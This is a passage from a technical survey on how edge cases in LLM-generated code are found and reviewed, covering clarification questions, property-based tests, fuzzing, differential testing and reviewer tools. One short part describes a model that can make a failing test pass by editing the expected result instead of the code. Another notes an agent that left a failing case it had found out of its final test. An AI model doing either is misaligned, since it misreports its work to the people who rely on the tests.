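| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

The first column is probably a little too strict, because it counts a sensible question as unnecessary if the researchers hadn't thought of it. The effect on the code was small. GPT-5.5's pass@1 was 64.6 percent with CONTRA and 62.5 percent when the model decided for itself. Contest problems often include examples, which may make the missing details easy to guess.

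These findings suggest asking for more than "edge cases". No study has tested this exact wording, but a prompt could say:

> Before writing any code, divide each input into classes and list the values at and next to each boundary. For each case, give an example call, two plausible behaviours, and the sentence in the request that decides between them, or "not stated" if there is none. Leave out cases that raise the same question as an earlier one.

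A model can also write the list after the code is finished. CONTRA presents a plugin for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in which a separate model reads the finished change and lists the decisions that the request left open. On 40 small tasks, the plugin reported 262 decisions, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own account of its work.

### Whether agents ask about real projects

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 100 software projects based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace. The original clients had each paid at least 4,000 dollars. An agent receives an incomplete request and some project files. It can ask unlimited questions of another model, which plays the client and has the full requirements. The agent must then build the software without further help, and it succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.

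The best model, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in 67 percent of the projects, and the weakest in 39 percent. For two models, the researchers also measured the success rate with no questions and with the full requirements.

| Model | No questions | Agent's own questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Questions made far more difference here than in the contest problems, probably because nobody can guess a business's rules. But the agents stopped asking too early, although nothing prevented them from continuing. By then, the client had fully revealed an average of only 34 to 54 percent of the requirements missing from the request, depending on the model.

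This is partly because the simulated client is instructed to withhold edge cases until the agent asks about the decision they affect. If the agent asks for everything at once, the client asks which part the agent wants to discuss. Real clients may be more forthcoming, but a specific question such as "What should the filter return when nothing matches?" is still easier to answer than "Are there any edge cases?"

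When the same two models could keep asking questions while they wrote the code, their success rates fell to 26 and 13 percent. The researchers suspect that the agents confused old assumptions with new answers. It is therefore better to settle questions before coding starts. Sending them together also saves time, and *ClarEval* (2026) reports poor efficiency among agents that ask one question at a time. A question that depends on an earlier answer can wait for a second round.

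A model can answer a question about an edge case correctly and still write code that mishandles it, so each answer should also become a test. In one project, malformed records had to raise a ValueError, while a valid but empty history had to give an empty result. GPT-5.6 Luna stated this rule correctly when asked, but its program first converted the input to a list, which turned an invalid empty dictionary into a valid empty list.

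None of these experiments shows what happens when the owner doesn't know the answer. The client in SWE-Clar had the full requirements, the participants in the ClarifyGPT study had the tests, and the answers in ClarifyCodeBench came from the deleted text. A restaurant manager probably can't say whether division should round towards minus infinity, but the manager can say who should get the odd cent when three people share a one-dollar refund.

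### When the list is long enough

CONTRA stops looking for questions after two consecutive rounds add nothing new. In the tests, about four rounds found most of the missing details that the method could find. Later rounds mainly added questions that matched none of the missing details.

Long lists also tend to include invented requirements. For `split_bill`, a model might suggest tips, foreign currencies or a discount for children. The owner should remove these new features unless the restaurant needs them. An agent can also add such features without asking. In a demonstration of the CONTRA plugin, an agent had to add support for the Brotli compression format to a Python library, but its code also declared support for other formats, including Zstandard.

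The model's own view of whether a list is complete is a poor guide. *Imandra CodeLogician* (2026) describes a test in which five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered questions about 50 programs with many interacting conditions. One measure was how well they estimated the number of distinct scenarios:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + log₂(difference from the true number + 1))

A perfect estimate scores 1, and an estimate off by one scores 0.5. The average was 0.186, about the score of a single estimate that is off by 20. Answers without a number scored zero, which lowered the average. The true numbers came from the paper's own analysis tool, so its developers had an interest in the outcome. Still, the models often underestimated the number of scenarios by a wide margin.

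The same model may also miss the same cases across several rounds. In Jurkiewicz and colleagues' experiment, each person found only a fraction of the events the whole group found, so a second person or a different model may add more cases than another round with the same model. For example, a waiter might know that guests sometimes leave before the bill arrives.

The most practical check is to compare the list with the inputs and the contract. Every class of input should have at least one case, every boundary should have a value on each side, and every precondition should have a call that breaks it. Every external dependency should have a case in which it fails. The table for `split_bill` doesn't quite pass this check because it has no call with text in place of a number.

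## Finding missing cases by running and analysing the code

A list of cases contains only those that a person or a model thought of. Running the code on many inputs, or analysing it with a tool, can find others. Every method needs a way to recognise a failure, and that choice largely determines which missing cases it can find.

### Example tests at the boundaries

The simplest method is to call the function with a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. With pytest, two short tests cover three of the problem calls for `split_bill`:

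```python
import pytest

def test_odd_cent():
    assert split_bill(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("n", [0, -2])
def test_impossible_headcount(n):
    with pytest.raises(ValueError):
        split_bill(100, n)
```

The second test runs once for each headcount and passes only if the function raises a ValueError. The one-line version fails all three checks.

Example tests need an expected result for every input, and models often get it wrong. Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests for 16 HumanEval problems whose official solutions fail on edge cases or on inputs that make them run very slowly. They discarded 48 of its 468 example tests because the test code had errors or the expected result was wrong. The remaining example tests exposed 11 of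 the 16 faults.

### Property-based testing

A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs, so nobody has to work out each result. Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, describe its two parts. A generator draws inputs that meet the precondition, and an oracle checks the rule on each input and its output. In Hypothesis, a Python library for such tests, a test for `split_bill` could look like this:

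```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(st.integers(0, 100_000), st.integers(1, 1000))
def test_shares_sum_to_total(total_cents, n):
    assert sum(split_bill(total_cents, n)) == total_cents
```

Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default. For three diners, the rule holds only when the total is a multiple of 3, so it fails for two thirds of totals. Ten random totals would all miss the fault only about once in 59,000 attempts. For n diners, the rule fails for (n − 1)/n of totals, so the fault is even easier to find with larger parties.

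After a failure, Hypothesis shrinks the input by looking for a smaller one that still fails. The first failure might be 84,211 cents split between 617 diners. The smallest is 1 cent split between two diners, where the function returns [0, 0] and a reviewer can easily see that the cent is missing.

A weak rule lets faults through. In an example from Naziri and colleagues, a test checks only that a list is in order, so a sorting function passes even if it drops half the entries. According to the survey *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), models often write rules that are trivial, such as checking only the type of the result, or that don't hold for the function at all. For `split_bill`, the `post` function from the contract is a much stronger rule than checking only the sum.

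#### Why boundaries have to be put in on purpose

The test above never tries zero diners, because its generator starts at 1. Suppose someone extends the range to 0–1000, with each of the 1,001 headcounts equally likely. The chance that 100 draws include a zero is

1 − (1000/1001)^100 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5 percent. More generally, if a share ε of inputs exposes a fault, the number of draws needed to keep the chance of missing it down to δ is

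log δ ÷ log(1 − ε), rounded up

Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* to decide how many samples to take when they compare programs. The formula gives 2,998 draws for a 95 percent chance of trying zero diners, and about three million if the fault also needs a zero total drawn from a range of the same size.

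Hypothesis favours the ends of a range, so it would be more likely than an even draw to pick zero if the range started there. But a boundary can also lie in the middle, as zero does between −1000 and 1000. It is safer to test the boundary values separately, or to add them to a random test with Hypothesis's `@example`.

Tanaka and colleagues' experiment shows this happening when a model writes the tests. In one problem, all the property-based tests required n to be at least 1, so they missed a fault that occurs when n is zero or negative. The example tests found it because they included 0, −1 and −7. In another problem, the example tests went only up to 35 and missed a fault that the property-based tests found by going up to 100, where the function became too slow to finish. Each kind of test exposed 11 of the 16 faults, and together they exposed 13. One of the three faults that both missed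 occurs only when n = 0 and p = 1.

A generator can also start from sensible inputs and change them slightly. *VeriScale* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this to extend VERINA, the benchmark of Lean programs and contracts. A model suggests the first inputs, and the software then alters them, for instance by adding a whole number from −2 to 2 to an integer or multiplying the integer by such a number. If it alters a headcount of 2 this way, one change in five gives 0 and one in ten gives −2, compared with one draw in 1,001 above.

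VeriScale sorts the inputs by whether they meet the precondition and keeps the ones that don't, which EvalPlus discards. When it trims the collection, it prioritises common violations such as empty lists, zeros, negative numbers and lists of mismatched lengths. The average number of invalid inputs per task rose from 0.65 to 119.

On the larger set of tests, GPT-5.5's score for writing contracts fell from 68.8 to 44.4 percent, and its score for writing code fell from 96.8 to 86.2 percent. VeriScale uses invalid inputs only to check whether a contract rejects them, so the drop in the code score comes from the increase in valid inputs, from about 6 per task to 370. The code that lost points was therefore wrong on inputs it was supposed to handle.

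### Agents that look for the rules themselves

Finding a good rule takes time. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that does this for existing Python packages. It reads a module's code and documentation, and checks how other code calls it, to find rules the module is meant to follow. A common one is the round trip rule, that decoding an encoded value must return the original. The agent then writes Hypothesis tests, runs them, and decides whether each failure is a bug or a mistake in the test.

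Using Claude Opus 4.1, the agent produced 984 bug reports on 933 modules from 100 packages, at a cost of about $5,500. The researchers reviewed 50 reports from the 80 percent the model rated highest. They judged 56 percent to be valid bugs and 32 percent worth reporting. They sent five to the maintainers, who accepted fixes for three. One was in NumPy, Python's main numerical library, where a function that should return only non-negative random numbers sometimes returned negative ones.

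Maaz and colleagues estimate a cost of $9.93 per valid bug. They left the lowest-rated fifth of the reports out of their sample, and the estimate assumes that those reports are valid as often as the rest. If none of them were valid, the cost would be about $12.40, which is still cheap compared with an hour of a programmer's time.

The agent couldn't always tell a bug from a deliberate choice. It found that a date library's Easter function sometimes returns a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of differences between calendar systems, but admitted it was confusing.

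Naziri and colleagues later ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, including PostgreSQL, PyTorch and two compilers. They reported 180 bugs. Maintainers had confirmed 109 and rejected 3, and had not yet responded to the other 68. Of the confirmed bugs, 65 were new, and other people had also reported the remaining 44. Few reports were rejected because the researchers read and reproduced each bug before reporting it. In a separate sample of 30 unfiltered test failures, only 9 were real bugs.

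Only 24 of the 180 bugs were crashes, uncaught exceptions or hangs. The other 156 were wrong results, which a test can detect only if it has a rule to check them against. One was an edge case in the database ArangoDB, where the function for replacing part of a string returned null instead of an empty string when the original string was empty. The agent's test caught this by comparing the function's output with that of Python's `replace`.

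The agent rarely tests for missing guard clauses. It is instructed to prefer a test that leaves out some valid inputs to one that includes invalid ones, and only 6.1 percent of its tests mainly checked whether the program rejects an invalid input. It can also leave a failing case it has found out of its final test. In one PyTorch session, the agent reported that a function failed when there were no dimensions to rearrange, but its final test excluded that input. It is therefore worth saving the agent's reports along with its tests.

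### Fuzzing

Fuzzing runs a program on very large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes and hangs. Many fuzzers also record which branches of the code each input reaches, and focus on altering the inputs that reach new branches. Detecting a crash doesn't require a rule for what the correct output is, so fuzzing works even on code that has no specification.

A fuzzer would soon find that `split_bill` crashes when given zero diners or text, and might find that a huge headcount exhausts memory. It wouldn't report the missing cent or the empty list, because the function returns normally in both cases.

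Naziri and colleagues compared their agent's tests with two compiler fuzzers, MetaMut and GrayC, giving each 12 hours on 20 processor cores. MetaMut found 23 crashes, GrayC 4 and the agent's tests 4. Neither fuzzer found any of the agent's crashes. The comparison favours the fuzzers, which exercised the whole of each compiler, while the agent's tests covered 30 features of each and weren't written to find crashes. The researchers suggest combining the two, with a fuzzer supplying the inputs and a model supplying rules from the documentation.

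*A Multi-Agent Framework for Stateful Inference-Time Search* (Lalan, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses a model to steer the search for edge cases. The first round uses fixed rules, such as boundary values and equivalence classes. In later rounds, the model proposes new inputs after seeing the earlier ones and their scores. An input scores well if it raises exceptions, runs more of the code, and gives different outputs on mutants, which are copies of the program with small deliberate changes.

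On 48 files from real Python projects, the search with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model produced tests that ran 29.8 percent of the lines, against 25.4 percent for the best of six simpler prompts. It reached slightly fewer branches, 16.6 against 17.4 percent. On HumanEval, its tests ran 90.0 percent of the lines, against 90.9 percent for the best simpler prompt. In about 62 percent of the HumanEval problems, the fixed rules were enough and the search never called the model. For small functions, a program that lists boundary values may often be enough without a model.

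These percentages measure how much code ran, which is a poor guide to omissions, because a missing guard clause leaves no line uncovered.

### Symbolic execution and bounded model checking

Symbolic execution finds rare inputs by solving for them. The tool runs the function on symbols instead of numbers and collects the conditions that lead down each path. A solver then looks for values that satisfy those conditions and break a rule. For three diners and the rule that the shares add up to the total, it has to solve

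total = 3q + r, 0 ≤ r < 3, 3q ≠ total

One solution is q = 0 and r = 1, a bill of 1 cent. The tool can also treat division by zero as a separate path, so it finds n = 0 directly, even if random inputs would be very unlikely to include it. CrossHair, which Richter and Wehrheim used to check contracts, works this way.

The equations become harder when n is also unknown, because the solver must then handle n × q, a product of two unknowns. The number of paths is a bigger problem in longer functions. Each independent branch can double it, so 20 branches in a row can give more than a million paths. Code that calls a database or a payment service is also difficult to turn into equations.

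Bounded model checking translates the program into a formula that covers every run up to a fixed size, for example with no loop repeating more than ten times. If the solver finishes, it has either found a violation or shown that none exists within that limit. With a limit of ten, it would miss a bug in `split_bill` that appears only when a loop reaches the eleventh diner. Like property-based testing, both methods find a silent failure only if someone has written down a rule that the failure breaks.

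### Exceptions that can escape

A static analysis examines code without running it. To find out which exceptions can escape from a function, it starts with those the function can raise, adds those that can escape from the functions it calls, and removes those the function catches. `split_bill` can raise a ZeroDivisionError. `charge_table` calls `split_bill` without a handler, so the error can also escape from `charge_table`, and then from `close_evening`.

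Java's compiler does a limited version of this. For some types of exception, called checked exceptions, it rejects code that neither catches the exception nor declares that it may escape. The exception caused by division by zero isn't one of these types.

The analysis covers every path, including those that no test runs, but it produces false alarms because it may not establish that `charge_table` never passes a zero. It also misses the problem with `split_bill(100, -2)`, which raises no exception.

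#### Tests for exceptions the code already raises

Developers write few tests for exceptions. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *exLong*, collected 111,230 tests from 562 Java projects, and only 12,574 (about 11 percent) check that the code raises an exception. They excluded projects with no such tests, so the share across all projects is probably lower.

Their tool, exLong, writes these tests with a model. It takes a statement that raises an exception, traces the calls that lead to it, and combines the conditions along the way into one. Suppose `split_bill` had the guard clause `if n < 1`, and `charge_table` passed it `guests` as `n`. The combined condition for a test of `charge_table` would be `guests < 1`, and the model would write a test that makes it true.

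exLong's model is a 7-billion-parameter CodeLlama with further training. It wrote a working test that reached the chosen statement in 59 percent of cases, compared with 48 percent for GPT-3.5. Those prompts included the name of the human-written test, which often gives the condition away, as in "should_fail_if_time_provider_is_null". Without the name, exLong stayed at 60 percent and GPT-3.5 fell to 32.

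exLong can test only exceptions that the code already raises on purpose. The one-line `split_bill` has no such statement, so the tool would have nothing to aim at. It is useful after someone has added the guard clauses, to confirm that they work.

### Comparing several generated versions

Differential testing runs several versions of a program on the same inputs and looks for differences in the results. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) explains that this can help when there is no oracle to supply the correct output, because when two implementations of the same specification disagree, at least one must be wrong. The method suits generated code because a model can write ten versions in a few minutes.

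Valentin and colleagues turned this into a measure they call incoherence, the probability that two independently generated programs give different outputs on a random input. The error is the probability that one program gives a wrong output. Two programs can disagree only if the first is wrong or the second is, so

incoherence ≤ 2 × error

If pairs of programs disagree on 10 percent of inputs, the programs are wrong on at least 5 percent on average. One study tested 16 models on two sets of short Python problems, with ten programs per problem. In one set, disagreement revealed 69 percent of the problems where a model made errors, and in the other it revealed 66 percent, with no false alarms in either.

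Comparing implementations avoids false alarms only when each input has exactly one correct output. The original request for `split_bill` allows both [34, 33, 33] and [33, 33, 34], so a disagreement between those two would show that the request leaves the order open, not that the code has a bug. *CornerCase* (2026) reports the same difficulty in tests of network protocols, where the specification allows some differences between implementations. Its method has a model rank the differences before a person reviews them.

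#### When every version has the same omission

If all the programs make the same mistake, the incoherence is zero even though every program is wrong, so low incoherence doesn't imply low error. ClarifyGPT's check has the same weakness.

Suppose a share p of generated programs loses the odd cent and the rest return [34, 33, 33]. The chance that ten programs disagree is

1 − p^10 − (1 − p)^10

| Programs that lose the cent | Chance that ten programs disagree |
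|---|---|
| 50% | 99.8% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 99% | 10% |
| 100% | 0% |

Comparing programs is less likely to expose an omission when more of them share it. Tambon and Papadakis similarly object that comparison methods assume incorrect programs will differ from one another.

Using different models helps less than one might hope, because their programs can fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program independently, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using agents from several companies to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 combinations of agent, model and language, 48 produced a program that passed 200 initial tests. When these 48 programs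 were run on a million random inputs, at least two failed together on 429 of them, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. The researchers traced many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

Several versions were still better than one. When three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131 per million inputs. But a vote picks the most common answer, so if two out of three versions of `split_bill` lose the cent, the result is [33, 33, 33].

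### A crash doesn't determine the right behaviour

A fuzzer can find that `split_bill(100, 0)` crashes, but it can't determine whether the function should raise a clearer error, return an empty list or do something else. This is an example of the oracle problem, the difficulty of deciding what counts as a correct output.

EvoSuite and Randoop, two established tools that generate tests for Java code, treat the code's current behaviour as correct. Given a Java version of `split_bill`, such a tool could write a test that requires [33, 33, 33] for three diners. The test would pass until somebody fixed the bug. Tests like this are useful for detecting later changes, but they can't expose an existing omission.

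Models have a similar weakness when they write tests from existing code. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites an experiment in which generated tests detected 25 percent of faults, but only about 14 percent when the model worked from faulty code. It therefore makes sense to have the model write tests from the contract, without the code in the prompt if possible.

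Solutions known to be correct or incorrect help improve tests, but they are rarely available for new code. *CodeContests-O* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) improved the tests for contest problems by running them on hundreds of correct and incorrect solutions per problem. The improved tests still rejected about 11 percent of the correct solutions and accepted about 9 percent of the incorrect ones.

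Automatic repair makes the oracle problem more serious, because a tool may act on a wrong expectation before anyone has seen it. In *LLMLOOP*, Ravi, Bradshaw and colleagues (2026) built a system that sends errors back to the model in five loops: compiler errors, failures of supplied tests, static analysis warnings, failures of generated tests, and mutants that the generated tests didn't detect. They tried it with GPT-4o-mini on 164 Java problems, ten times each.

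| After this step | Problems solved on average | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 117.5 | |
| Compiler errors | 125.3 | 7.8 |
| Tests supplied with the problem | 130.4 | 5.1 |
| Static analysis | 130.5 | 0.1 |
| Tests written by the model | 132.5 | 2.0 |
| Tests written by EvoSuite | 132.6 | 0.1 |

More than half of the improvement came from getting the code to compile, which is unrelated to edge cases. The supplied tests, whose expected results were known to be correct, helped more than the generated ones, partly because of the order of the steps: each step could fix only the problems that earlier ones had left. The static analysis looked for flaws such as unused variables and empty handlers, so its tiny gain isn't evidence that tools that trace exceptions are ineffective.

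When one of the model's own tests fails, LLMLOOP has the model decide whether to change the code, the test or both. Suppose a test expects [34, 33, 33] and the code returns [33, 33, 33]. The model could make the test pass by correcting the code or by changing the expected result, but the second change would leave the team with a passing test for the wrong behaviour. To prevent this, a team can stop the model from editing expected results that come from the contract. If the contract doesn't cover a failing call, the tool should send the shrunk input and the code's response to the function's owner before anyone attempts a repair.

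## Putting the proposed handling to a reviewer

Running the code may show that `split_bill(100, -2)` returns an empty list, but a reviewer still has to decide what it should do instead. The reviewer is usually the function's owner or someone who knows the restaurant better than the code. Few restaurant managers could make that decision from a traceback or forty lines of Python.

Researchers have tried at least three ways of presenting a case to a reviewer: a test that the reviewer accepts or rejects, a readable description of the code with doubtful lines marked, and a pair of neighbouring inputs with an explanation of why their results differ.

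### A test to accept or reject

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, describe a system called TiCoder that shows the user one test at a time. For `split_bill`, it might ask whether `split_bill(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]` is right. The user can answer without reading any code. TiCoder works as follows:

1. A model writes many candidate programs and many tests for the same request.
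2. TiCoder runs every test on every program.
3. It shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly.
4. The user answers "pass", "fail" or "undefined". "Undefined" means that the input breaks a precondition.
5. TiCoder removes the programs that contradict the answer and goes back to step 3, up to a set number of questions.
6. It ranks the remaining programs by how many of the generated tests they pass.

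In a second version, a user who answers "fail" also supplies the correct result.

To choose the test in step 3, TiCoder gives each one a score:

score = smaller of (passes, fails) ÷ larger of (passes, fails)

A program that crashes on a test counts as neither a pass nor a fail. Suppose six of ten candidates are the one-line `split_bill`, and the other four distribute any leftover cents and raise a `ValueError` for an impossible headcount.

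| Test | Pass | Fail | Crash | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `split_bill(100, 3) == [34, 33, 33]` | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.67 |
| `split_bill(100, 2) == [50, 50]` | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `split_bill(100, -2) == []` | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The test with three diners makes a good question, because "pass" removes six programs and "fail" removes four. The test with minus two diners gets the same score as a test that every program passes, although some programs return a value and others raise an exception. The formula doesn't count that difference, which is the main one in many edge cases. Counting an exception as another possible result would fix this.

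#### When the answer is "undefined"

Fakhoury and colleagues give the example of `zero_count`, a function whose reference solution divides by zero if the list is empty. The model proposed the test `zero_count([]) == 0`. Of 80 different candidate programs, 8 passed the test, 11 failed it and 61 crashed. The test's score was 8 ÷ 11, or 0.73, the highest of any test, so TiCoder asked about it first. The answer was "undefined", and TiCoder removed none of the candidates.

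That answer came from the reference solution, which stood in for a human user, and the researchers treated its crash as "undefined". A human owner might have wanted 0 or a clear error message. TiCoder's question covered an important edge case, but the answer didn't rule out returning 0, returning something else or crashing. A reviewer needs to be able to answer "raise a ValueError", because "undefined" doesn't specify that behavior.

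A "fail" can also leave the intended behaviour open. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request for the elements that two lists share. The user rejects a test that expects `[2, 2]` for the lists `[1, 2, 2]` and `[2, 2, 3]`. This is enough to show what the user wants, because `[2]` is the obvious alternative. But a user who rejects `[]` for `split_bill(100, -2)` might want an error, a single share of 100 cents, or two shares of 50.

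#### What happened with real users

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people, six from industry and nine from academia. (Lahiri's later account calls them all professional developers.) In each of three tasks, participants had to find the one correct program among five, or say that none was correct. In one task, they saw only the programs. In another, they first accepted or rejected two tests, and in the third, they first supplied the results for two calls.

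| | Programs only | Accept or reject tests | Supply results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Cognitive load (0–100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Accepting or rejecting tests led to significantly more correct choices than seeing only the programs. The improvement from supplying results was not significant, and neither were the differences in time. Some of the benefit probably came from having fewer programs to check, since correct answers removed one or two of the five.

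People made more mistakes on edge cases when they had to work out the result themselves than when they were shown a proposed one. For example, one function finds the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1, 2, 4, 6], the correct result is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed result accepted it, but half of those who had to work it out answered 3.

A proposed result therefore helps when it is right. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also have accepted 3 if the test had proposed it. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Brun and colleagues, 2026), 86 programmers did judge correct assertions more accurately (74 percent) than incorrect ones (49 percent). In TiCoder, a wrong answer removes every correct program. The researchers consider it essential that people can skip a question.

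#### What happened with a simulated user

For larger tests, Fakhoury and colleagues used the reference solution to answer every question. They acknowledge that this gives an upper limit, because a real user is sometimes wrong or unsure. On 427 short Python problems, pass@1 for one version of GPT-4 rose from 67.1 to 81.6 percent after one question and to 83.7 percent after five. Most of the gain came with the first question, so the choice of that question matters.

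The paper's abstract reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five questions, but the detailed results don't support this. Even when the simulated user also supplied correct results, the gain averaged 33.5 points across the seven models and two benchmarks. The gain was between 16 and 22 points for GPT-3.5 and the two GPT-4 versions.

The baseline was a program picked at random from the candidates, whereas TiCoder ranks them by the tests they pass. Some of the gain may come from this ranking rather than from the user's answers.

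### A readable account of the code

A test covers only one call, whereas verifiable literate programming (VLP) translates the whole program into restricted English and marks the lines that may not match what the user wants. Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) present the method in *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* and intend it for both programmers and people who can't read code.

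#### The bugs that people could recognise

Yuan and colleagues first studied which bugs a reader could find this way. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 148 difficult Python tasks that involve many library calls, and collected about 200 bugs from each model. Two experienced programmers then judged whether each bug was recognisable from the English version.

They could recognise 169 of the 203 bugs from Opus (83.3 percent) and 156 of the 191 from DeepSeek (81.7 percent). For most of these, they needed only the faulty line and a few lines around it. The other bugs mostly involved details of Python and its libraries, such as what a particular argument means.

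Underspecified requests caused 43.6 to 46.7 percent of the recognisable bugs, depending on the model, and more than a third of all bugs. In these cases, the model made a plausible choice that nobody had confirmed. It might filter out records that the user wanted to keep, or silently return a fallback value instead of reporting an error.

This figure is better evidence on unclear requests than Chen and colleagues' 56 percent, which includes ordinary misunderstandings. It may still be too high for everyday work, because benchmark tests sometimes require things that no user would mention. In one task, the program had to record deleted files, and the tests checked that it called a specific logging function.

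The share of recognisable bugs is probably an overestimate as well. The two programmers could see the failed tests and error messages, so they knew what to look for.

#### How VLP produces its questions

VLP first parses the generated Python into a tree of its grammatical parts. Fixed rules then turn most parts into English, so that a condition becomes a sentence starting with "If" and a loop becomes one starting with "For each". The rules don't leave out lines that turn out to matter, as a model's free summary might. Library calls are handled differently because their names can be hard to understand. A model describes each call in a short phrase, and the rules supply its inputs and say where its result goes.

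VLP then splits both the request and the English account into small units, each with a single action, condition or formula. For each unit of the request, it finds the three most similar units of the account, and a model selects the ones that correspond. Using these pairs, called trace links, the model can compare a few lines at a time and write questions about possible mismatches.

| What VLP finds | Question for the user |
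|---|---|
| Part of the request has no match in the code | Should the program do this? |
| Part of the code has no match in the request | Do you want this extra behaviour? |
| The request allows more than one reading | Which one do you mean? |
| Linked parts differ in an operation or value | Which is right? |
| The order or conditions differ | When should this happen? |

The user sees each question next to the line it concerns, and can accept a suggested fix, keep the line or write a comment. VLP changes the code to match and translates it again.

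Once the user has approved the account, VLP checks its assertions with CrossHair, and a model checks the library calls. If CrossHair finds an input that breaks an assertion, VLP sends it back to the model for repair. These checks can show that the code breaks an approved rule, but not that the user approved the wrong rule.

The trace links seem important. On the difficult tasks, GPT-5.4's pass@1 was 91.9 percent with the full method and 72.3 percent without the links.

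#### Why a missing check is harder to mark

Suppose a model adds `if n < 1: return []` to `split_bill`. The English account now has a sentence about headcounts below 1, which the request doesn't mention, so VLP can ask whether the user wants an empty list in that case.

The one-line version has no such sentence, so if the request doesn't mention impossible headcounts either, neither side has an unmatched part. The model might still flag the division as ambiguous for such inputs, but the links don't show the problem. Yuan and colleagues similarly report that many of VLP's remaining failures involve operations the request never mentions. VLP is therefore better suited to reviewing existing handling than to finding missing handling, and it makes sense to add cases found by running the code.

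#### How far the scores depend on simulated users

Yuan and colleagues tested VLP with GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 1,140 general programming tasks and 30 tasks from finance papers. Across the models and benchmarks, pass@1 ranged from 28.7 to 73.2 percent without VLP and from 65.4 to 93.5 percent with it. On the general tasks, VLP clearly outperformed ClarifyGPT, TiCoder and PInG, a method in which users review and edit comments line by line.

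All of these scores come from a simulated user, a language model that could see the correct program. It could answer only the questions each method produced, but the program gave it the intended behaviour in every edge case. A real reviewer, such as a restaurant manager, has no correct program to consult and may never have considered a party of minus two.

The methods also differed in what the simulated user could answer: VLP's could correct a marked line, while TiCoder's could only give test results. A method that lets the user say more will do better if the user knows everything. This advantage of VLP is real, but it is likely to be smaller with people who are unsure.

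To check the simulation, three people scored its answers and those of real users from 0 to 2 for correctness. The researchers then calculated an agreement score:

agreement = 1 − (average difference between the simulated and human scores ÷ 2)

For VLP, agreement between the simulated user and the human users was 0.69, an average difference of 0.62 points on the two-point scale. Agreement among the human users was 0.72, so the simulated user differed from people only slightly more than they differed from one another. The measure doesn't show whose answers were better.

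The study with real users had eight participants, half of them experienced programmers, and eight tasks that the initial code had failed. Each person used each method on two tasks, so there were only 16 attempts per method. VLP had the best combination of correctness and time on the longer tasks, but slowed people down on short ones. Participants also rated it highest for finding problems and understanding the code.

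With GPT-5.4, real users achieved a lower pass rate than the simulated user did. The real users worked only on tasks where the first attempt had failed, so the gap doesn't show how much human error contributed.

VLP can also produce a great many questions, averaging 8.8 per general task and 86 per finance task with GPT-5.4. More than half led to a code change, but few reviewers would give 86 questions the same attention.

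### A pair of neighbouring inputs

A third approach is to show the reviewer two similar inputs with different results and explain what changes between them. *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) tested explanations that GPT-4.1 wrote for 20 such pairs. In one pair, an email address with a single dot in the middle of the name was valid, but one with two dots in a row was not.

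For `split_bill`, the most revealing pair is probably this one:

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| `split_bill(100, 0)` | ZeroDivisionError |
| `split_bill(100, -1)` | [] |

Reducing the headcount by one turns an error into a result that looks normal. A reviewer can see that the function treats two impossible headcounts differently, and that probably nobody planned this.

Pairs are less useful when the result should change but doesn't. When splitting either 99 or 100 cents between three diners, the function returns [33, 33, 33]. A search for neighbouring inputs with different results would miss this pair, although a reviewer could easily see the missing cent by comparing the two calls.

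#### Ratings and a false explanation

Akbarova and colleagues surveyed 14 practitioners and 13 researchers, with a median of ten years' experience, and later interviewed six of them. The 20 pairs came from four functions, which checked email addresses, formatted file sizes, created dates and calculated body mass index. Respondents rated each explanation from 1 to 5 without being told that a model had written it.

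The averages were 3.8 for correctness and 3.7 each for clarity, completeness and usefulness. Of the ratings, 63.5 percent were 4 or 5, and 17 percent were 1 or 2. Each explanation was limited to 150 characters, which may have lowered the completeness scores.

One explanation was false. The two inputs were dates in August of the years 199 and 200, and the results were "0199-08-05" and "0200-08-05". GPT-4.1 said the year in the result changed from three digits to four, but both results have four-digit years. The median usefulness rating fell to 2.

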